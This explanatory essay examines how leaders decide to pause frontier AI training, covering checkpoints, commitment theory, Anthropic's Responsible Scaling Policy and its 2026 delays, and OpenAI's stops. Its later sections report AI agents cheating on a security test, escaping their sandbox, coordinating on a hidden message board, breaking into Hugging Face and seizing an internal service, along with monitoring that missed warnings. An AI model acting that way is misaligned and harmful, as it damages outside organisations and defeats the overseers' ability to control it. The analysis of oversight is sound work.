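# How Leaders Decide to Pause or Halt Frontier AI Training

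## What it means to stop a training run, and what makes a promise to stop binding

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each new model comes from a training run, which is one continuous effort, lasting weeks or months, to produce or improve a model on a large set of chips. More capable models may also be more dangerous, so the leaders of these companies and of governments have had to consider whether to stop such runs.

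"Stopping" covers several acts. A pause has a stated date or condition for resuming, while a halt has neither. A delay postpones a run that has not begun. Pacing means continuing some training but slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

### What there is to stop

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that this stage alone can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. After testing, the company can let its own staff use the model and then release it to the public.

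A leader can step in at any of these points, and the later the stop, the more capability already exists. Delaying a run that has not begun wastes no finished work and leaves no new model to guard, but outsiders can't easily judge the delay because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. Stopping pretraining midway leaves a partly trained model. By the time RL begins, the company has a complete pretrained model, and a stop prevents only further improvement. Blocking internal use keeps staff from using the model and keeps the model from working on its own successor, which matters for recursive self-improvement, where AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Blocking public release keeps the model from customers but need not change anything inside the company. A company can use some of these stops without the others. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays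 AI model training by six weeks* reports that in late 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model and postponed some launches, while smaller-scale research continued.

Stopping an RL run requires a more careful order than stopping pretraining does. In an RL run, one set of machines, the rollout workers, runs copies of the model as they attempt tasks, and another, the learner, uses the scores from those attempts to adjust the model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the rollout workers keep generating while the learner recovers from a failure. An order to "stop training" that reached only the learner could leave many copies of the model still attempting tasks.

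### What happens when a run stops

Stopping a training run is technically routine. Meta's pretraining run for its largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). A single failed chip can stop the whole run. Engineers also stop runs on purpose, to change settings or move chips to other work.

Interrupting a training run is tolerable because of checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model from which the run can resume. As *SCOUT* (2026) explains, a checkpoint holds the model, the state of the optimizer (the procedure that works out how to adjust the model) and whatever else the run needs to continue. After a sudden failure, the model goes back to the last checkpoint and the company loses the computation done since then. *All is Not Lost* (2025) sets out to reduce that loss. A planned stop can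 avoid most of it, because the engineers can save a checkpoint first.

When a run stops, its chips stand idle or go to other work. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes a system that tries to save an extra checkpoint whenever the operator wants the chips back for online services, and that can later resume training on a different number of chips. So a company may be able to earn money from the hardware during a pause, which would make the pause cost less than the size of the cluster suggests.

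All this makes a stop easy to order and just as easy to reverse. The checkpoint that protects the company's investment also lets the same leader, or a successor, restart the run with little more than an instruction.

Stopping a training run also leaves existing models unaffected. They continue to serve customers and help researchers. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, remain on servers, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model. Research also continues unless someone stops it separately. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that progress depends on compute (the amount of calculation used in training), algorithms and data, so gains in one can cancel restrictions on another. A developer that pauses its large runs for a year but keeps improving its algorithms will resume with better methods, and may quickly make up much of the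 lost progress.

### Who can order a stop

A company's chief executive can order a training run stopped. The board of directors can do so over the executive's objection, and a safety committee may also have a say. Outsiders often cannot tell who makes the final decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. This probably leaves the choice with the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue.

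A regulator can order only what a statute allows, and few statutes cover stopping AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The survey mainly covers systems already in operation, so it is weak evidence about regulators' power to stop a training run. The United States has no federal stop statute, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing new models. According to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur), Amodei has since proposed letting regulators block training itself.

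A head of government acts through ministers, who have to find an existing power that roughly fits. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led Anthropic to take its model Fable 5 offline.

### The commitment problem

Any of these people may be able to bring about a stop, but persuading others that it will last is harder. This is a commitment problem, in which agreement is difficult because each side expects the other to gain later by breaking its word. Political scientists have developed the idea most fully in studying war.

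Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, starts with two states, A and B, dividing a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would destroy a share d of the territory's value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A, and if B concedes that much, A has no reason to fight. B then keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which exceeds its return from war, (1 − p)(1 − d), by d, the value that peace saves. If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the value, A gets 0.4 and B keeps 0.6, compared with the 0.4 B would get from war. As long as fighting destroys some of the territory's value, a bargain exists that leaves neither side worse off than war would.

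The bargain can also break down if the balance of power shifts over time. Suppose that the two states divide the territory's yield every year, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise next year from 50 to 90 per cent. A will then be able to demand 0.72 of the yield, leaving B with 0.28 a year, less than the 0.4 a year that B could expect from fighting now. A would willingly promise today not to use its future strength, but nothing will hold A to that promise once it is strong. B knows this and may attack before A grows stronger. Powell finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over assets that affect future bargaining power. In each case, large and rapid shifts in power break agreements that both sides would have preferred to keep.

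A frontier training run might produce a shift of that kind. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. Companies have no armies, but their position is similar in one respect. Two developers may both prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each would do better still if only the other stopped. A developer that cheats can also use its stronger model to build the next one, and the other may never catch up. A joint pause therefore depends heavily on verification, which is how outsiders check that a developer is keeping to a stop. This may also favour pacing, since smaller steps leave less to gain from any single breach.

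A developer can try to protect itself with a conditional pledge, a promise to stop only if named others stop too. This removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but it also means that nobody stops until the others have agreed.

A developer that makes a promise on its own has a related difficulty, because it relies on its later management to keep the promise. It promises in a calm year to stop if danger appears, but must keep that promise in a year when it may lose customers and its lead by stopping.

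### Four ways to bind a promise

A binding commitment is a promise that its maker cannot break, or cannot break without a serious penalty. In the classic statement of the idea, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself, by some "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He was writing about negotiators who bind themselves to get more from a hard bargain. A developer that promises to pause usually wants to reassure people instead, but it can use the same devices.

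Law is one way to make a promise to stop binding. Schelling gives the example of a government whose negotiators are bound by a statute that the legislature will not be back in session to change in time. They cannot concede, and the other side can see this. California's SB-53 backs AI developers' own promises with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their published safety frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains on tens of thousands of chips. The wording of the frameworks is a worse weakness, because a developer that has said only that it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate its framework by continuing to train.

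A contract can also make a promise binding. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling also saw that the seller can pay the third party to release the buyer. A contract not to train would have the same weakness, since whoever can enforce it can usually waive it. Two rivals who had signed a mutual pause could release each other once both wanted to resume. Making the same bet with many people would help, because buying all of them out might cost too much.

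A public pledge stakes the promiser's reputation. Schelling thought this a potent device, sometimes the only one, but it works only if the audience can see both the promise and what the promiser later does. That is hard with training, which happens inside private data centres. Vague wording weakens the pledge further, because a leader who wants to get out of it can look for a reading under which they have kept it.

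In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs, which helps in judging such pledges. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty they will face only if they back down, as when a president publicly promises voters to defend an ally. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset, whatever happens later, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, despite a greater risk of war. He conceded that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with separating two things scholars had often confused, the commitment created by tying hands and the signal sent by sinking costs.

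A chief executive can tie her hands by announcing that her company will start no new training run until an outside auditor approves. This works only if people will notice and punish a breach. If she instead leaves a cluster idle for two months, she sinks a cost. Her rivals learn that she takes the danger seriously enough to pay for it, but the money is gone whether or not she resumes training, so it gives her no reason to hold off in the third month. The rivals learn less if the chips serve customers in the meantime, because the pause then costs her company less.

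The costs of a long pause continue for as long as it lasts, so it does not quite fit either of Fearon's types. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) calls these installment costs and gives the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad as an example. A leader may be able to stop paying them, so they can need tied hands to back them up. Quek also describes reducible costs, which work rather like a deposit, in that the leader pays now and can offset the loss by keeping the promise. In his experiments, all four kinds of cost could raise credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. A developer could use reducible costs by posting a large bond that is refunded if it does not restart training early.

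The fourth way to make a promise to stop binding is to put the means of breaking it out of reach. Schelling's examples are an army that burns the bridge behind it and a bank vault with a time lock, which the staff cannot open early even under threat. For training, the equivalent would be for the developer to give up its chips or give somebody else the power to keep them switched off. An ordinary pause does not do this, because the developer keeps both the chips and the checkpoint.

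Leaders may not want to be bound at all. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that Schelling's picture fits the Cold War badly, because states avoided tying their hands for fear that a leader who could not back out might end up in the wrong war. The phrase "may consider" in the developers' policies looks like the same caution, and it has some reason behind it. If the trigger (the finding or event meant to set off a stop) is badly chosen, a leader bound to it may have to stop for a false alarm, or may face a danger that the trigger doesn't cover. Schelling also warned that two parties can commit to incompatible positions before either hears of the other's commitment, and then fail to reach agreement. But a leader who keeps the flexibility to avoid a mistaken stop can also use it to abandon a justified one, and outsiders have to guess how she will use it.

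### Five questions about any stop

Five questions help clarify what a particular decision to stop training means in practice. Who decided, and could anyone have overruled them? What triggered the decision, and how good was the evidence for that trigger at the time? Did the time pressure come from a rival's progress, a launch date or a danger already unfolding? What bound them to the decision afterwards: law, contract, reputation, physical limits or only their own intention? And what did someone have to show, and to whom, before training could resume?

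## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to the six-week delay of November 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop training if its safety work fell behind. The RSP is a voluntary framework for managing the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times, and in 2026 it held back some of its training.

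### The promise of 2023

The policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the day and ASL-3 to the next step up, and Anthropic left the higher levels for later.

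For training, this meant that Anthropic would have to pause temporarily whenever its models' abilities grew faster than it could build the safeguards. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the original as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Reaching the capability threshold would trigger a pause, and putting the missing safeguards in place would end it, regardless of what other companies did.

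But only Anthropic could enforce the promise. Its own staff judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that could elect part of the board. So the people who would have to accept a pause could also change the conditions for one. Of the four ways to make a promise binding, Anthropic had used only the public pledge.

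When Anthropic (2026) announced a later version of the policy, it explained that it had also hoped the policy would be a "forcing function" for its own staff, who would build safeguards in time because new models required them. A promise can work this way even if no outsider can enforce it, as long as employees believe management will delay a launch.

Anthropic's management did delay a release in February 2025, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful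 than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. But the model had already been built, and because the tests went well, he did not have to choose between a long delay and breaking the promise.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. By then it had dropped one part of its 2023 promise. It had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of the next threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force lacked those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, and Anthropic added that it had at least defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. The 2024 revision had also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months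 to six. Anthropic explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well.

That may be a good reason, and Anthropic published the changes. But a company that can change a promise before it comes due never has to break it. Stelling and colleagues assessed the policies before the 2026 rewrite and found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They nevertheless gave Anthropic the highest overall score of the twelve developers, 34 per cent.

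### Version 3.0 drops the unconditional promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations the requirement that a developer make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

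Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic adopted safeguards despite this uncertainty, but it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. It had also expected governments to help with the higher levels, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness instead. One company might not be able to build some of the higher-level safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

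Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic deserves credit for giving up the promise openly. It says it rejected the option of defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would comply. But it withdrew the promise before it had faced the choice of whether to pause, because it expected that keeping the promise would do harm. The ambiguity of the tests is also a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, since a developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could instead lower its threshold for pausing.

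In version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay, but the promises depend on where competitors stand. They cover "highly capable" models, which for now means models able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the case people worry about most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless.

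Under this version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve it. This extra approval offers some protection against a problem Stelling and colleagues had warned about, that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

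The people who made the promise can still release themselves from it. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders hold a share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust.

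### Why a lone promise is hard to keep

A small game makes the argument about rivals more precise. Developers A and B each decide whether to pause or continue without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. The same is true for B, so each gains 1 by continuing whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing. Trust doesn't help, because A would do better to continue even if it were certain that B would pause.

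Now suppose that continuing alone risks disaster for the developer that does it, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pause. Pausing is then worth 3p to A, and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so A should pause if p is above one half. At 60 per cent, A expects 1.8 from pausing and 1.6 from continuing. At 40 per cent, it expects 1.2 from pausing and 1.4 from continuing, so it should continue. Anything that makes B's pause more believable can therefore change A's decision.

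Much of the disagreement about pausing is over what a developer gains by racing ahead alone. People who think the next model might escape its maker's control see little to gain, while those who mainly fear a careless rival see more. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley puts numbers on the fear of a rival. If the chance of a good outcome is roughly 80 per cent when Anthropic builds AI quickly, but only 60 per cent when somebody else does, then Anthropic would be unwise to stop alone. But every developer can believe this of itself. If A and B each give themselves 80 per cent and the other 60, both will continue, and at least one of them will be wrong.

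*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a richer race, in which each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's s. If it is unsafe, everyone gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

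If two teams know each other's capability and the leader wins with safety s, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The follower will therefore cut its own safety to as low as (1 − e)s if that lets it win. To stay ahead, the leader can exceed that level by at most its lead in capability, so its safety can be no higher than the lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead would raise its safety to 0.8, and reducing enmity to 0.2 with the original lead would let it be fully safe.

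This resembles the part of version 3.0 under which Anthropic will delay for as long as it has a significant lead. In both cases, how cautious a developer can be depends on how far ahead it is.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. This is a problem for a conditional pledge, because a developer can keep one only if it knows what its rivals are doing. Inspectors might avoid this by reporting whether a rival is training while revealing as little as possible about how good its models are.

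With that kind of information, a conditional pledge solves even the first version of the two-developer game. Neither developer has to pause alone, so they choose between both pausing, for 3 each, and both continuing, for 1 each. Without it, whether the pledge works depends on how soon cheating is detected. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly and the developers have agreed to pause for a year. A developer that secretly continues gains an extra 1 a month until the other finds out and resumes, then loses 2 a month. It benefits only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. In a real race, it might benefit from a much shorter period of cheating, because it could keep the lead it gained.

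### The conditional position of June 2026

Anthropic moved towards a conditional pledge in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, which its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its internal repositories as of May, up from single digits before early 2025. Claude was becoming a main contributor to building its successors, which gave Anthropic a reason to want a way to slow down.

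The pledge applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. The blog called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is harsh, but a condition covering every rival is hard to meet. If there were five rivals and each was independently 80 per cent likely to join, the chance of all five joining would be about one in three.

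### The RL pause of summer 2026

Anthropic nonetheless paused the training it considered most hazardous that summer, without waiting for its rivals, and continued the rest. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company announced on 30 July that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had shown that Claude had hacked three organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk RL environments (sets of tasks and tools with which a model practises) for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

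This kind of pause is easier to order than the one Anthropic promised in 2023. The danger had already appeared, so nobody had to argue over an ambiguous test, and stopping some environments for a few weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a new generation of models.

### The delay from November to January

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first needed better security and alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

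Amodei insisted that no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as something the RSP required. It is less clear whether the policy might soon require one. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. That sounds close to the policy's definition of a highly capable model, which is two years' progress in one. But the policy uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, so METR's estimate doesn't settle whether a model meets that definition. Even if one did, the policy would require a delay on that ground only if Anthropic also had clear evidence of a lead.

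Despite the delay, Amodei still opposed a general stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be safe. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This statement is broader than anything in version 3.0, but it doesn't specify a threshold, a test or who would decide, whereas the 2023 policy at least named the capabilities that would count towards a pause. In a commentary on the essay, thezvi objected that Amodei had not explained why he would recognise that AI could no longer be built safely, or why he would then stop.

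### Can outsiders tell that the delay is real?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, since Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic also sets the security and alignment standard for resuming, decides when it has met that standard, and can revise it.

Even if the delay is real, it may barely slow Anthropic down. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have finished pretraining some models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. The known facts are compatible with that. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. This is more plausible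 because Anthropic has promised in its RSP not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. But a whistleblower can more easily expose a lie than a normal schedule generously described as a delay.

The share prospectus is better evidence, because a company that misleads investors there risks legal liability. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, before its stock market listing on 19 November, and told investors in it that it had delayed its next pretraining run by over a month. The decision was therefore at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it, so he did not invent it for the essay. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, accepts for this reason that Anthropic did delay something.

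The prospectus and the essay emphasise different purposes for the pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the purpose given to investors was to protect the weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. Amodei also gave better alignment as a purpose. Both may be true, but a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset, so waiting for better security shows little about how much profit it would give up for safety. Waiting for better alignment shows more, but the public has mainly Amodei's word that this was a purpose.

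The prospectus also describes delay as a commercial risk. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that such precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't take them. More than 80 per cent of the previous quarter's revenue had come from models less than six months old. A late model could therefore cost the company a great deal, though most of the loss would come months after the delay, when the model should have been on sale.

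Amodei responds to those who find six weeks trivial by arguing that the race is close. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is about half the gap between American rivals and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The sacrifice is then substantial, provided that Anthropic's other work doesn't make up the time and its rivals don't slow down too. OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training that year after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks on its rivals.

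Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors had known about the delay since October, and Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

### The 14-day wait

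Amodei announced a second restraint in the same essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it. He recommended that a law covering all frontier developers require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

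The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Without it, a new model could start work on its successor as soon as its own training ended, and each generation could shorten the time to the next. The wait sets a minimum delay before that work starts, which gives people time to examine the model. But two weeks is short, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. A 90-day wait would restrict Anthropic much more. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than seven weeks apart. If the models it uses for research arrived that quickly, a newer one would often be ready before the 90-day wait for its predecessor ended.

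The wait is also easy to evade, because the line between safety research and capability research is unclear. Using a model to study why training makes another model deceptive may also help staff learn how to train better ones. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Such a log could make the wait much easier to verify than the pretraining delay. An outside assessor with the log would need to check only when the model finished training, when it was first used for capability research, and how Anthropic had classified the jobs in between.

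## OpenAI's training stops after the Hugging Face attack, July to September 2026

Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. OpenAI also stopped some of its work in 2026, but each time in response to an incident or a worrying test result. The first stops came after OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running code and using other tools) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

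### The attack and the warnings before it

That summer OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

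The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. Some got onto the internet to look for solutions and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR later found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face.

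OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they took the service offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

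The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Colleagues had seen an agent use it in May, but that evidence had not reached the leaders, who needed it to decide whether to stop. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some of the early signals "should have" led to an earlier response. In the technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

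### The stops of July and August

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's staff found the agents after an alert on 19 July and linked them to the break-in the next day, nine days after the first intrusion.

OpenAI then stopped the tests within hours, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) of the model responsible and others derived from it. On 29 July it had to shut down another checkpoint from the same family. To stop a model, a company has to know where every copy is running, and OpenAI took more than a week to find them all.

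OpenAI also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. OpenAI had recently done something similar on a smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved unexpectedly. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

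OpenAI next paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the pause had ended, so outsiders could not have checked it while it was happening. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but if the pause followed the discovery of 20 July, it must have started between then and 4 August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* made clear that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

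On 7 August OpenAI found another reason to stop when it concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI stopped Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber concerns.

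On 18 August a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, while those that met the requirements continued. This stop was more preventive than the others, because OpenAI acted on what Astra might be able to do. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI already had evidence of the danger, because agents running on a different model from the same family had broken into its own systems on 19 July.

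OpenAI also held back its largest planned frontier RL run. It is unclear whether OpenAI delayed the run or paused it after it had begun. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", which suggests that it had not begun, but *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI "restarted" it on 28 August. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that the run was on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI explained that the new safety and security requirements were by then in place, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

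OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of the model, so holding them back delayed work on those versions but did not necessarily delay Astra itself.

### September: a wider pause and a cancelled release

Despite the new requirements, on 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited internet access because of a configuration error and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months. The pause followed reports that agents gathering data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks.

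The September pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped training on the day of the incident, whereas in July it took nine days to stop. It did not describe the restart until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

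Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It used its strongest models for such tests, so stopping all use of them would probably have removed a good way to check its repairs.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that the tests found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only after an agent had got out. By November, OpenAI had taken the stricter view that training frontier models was responsible only without live internet access.

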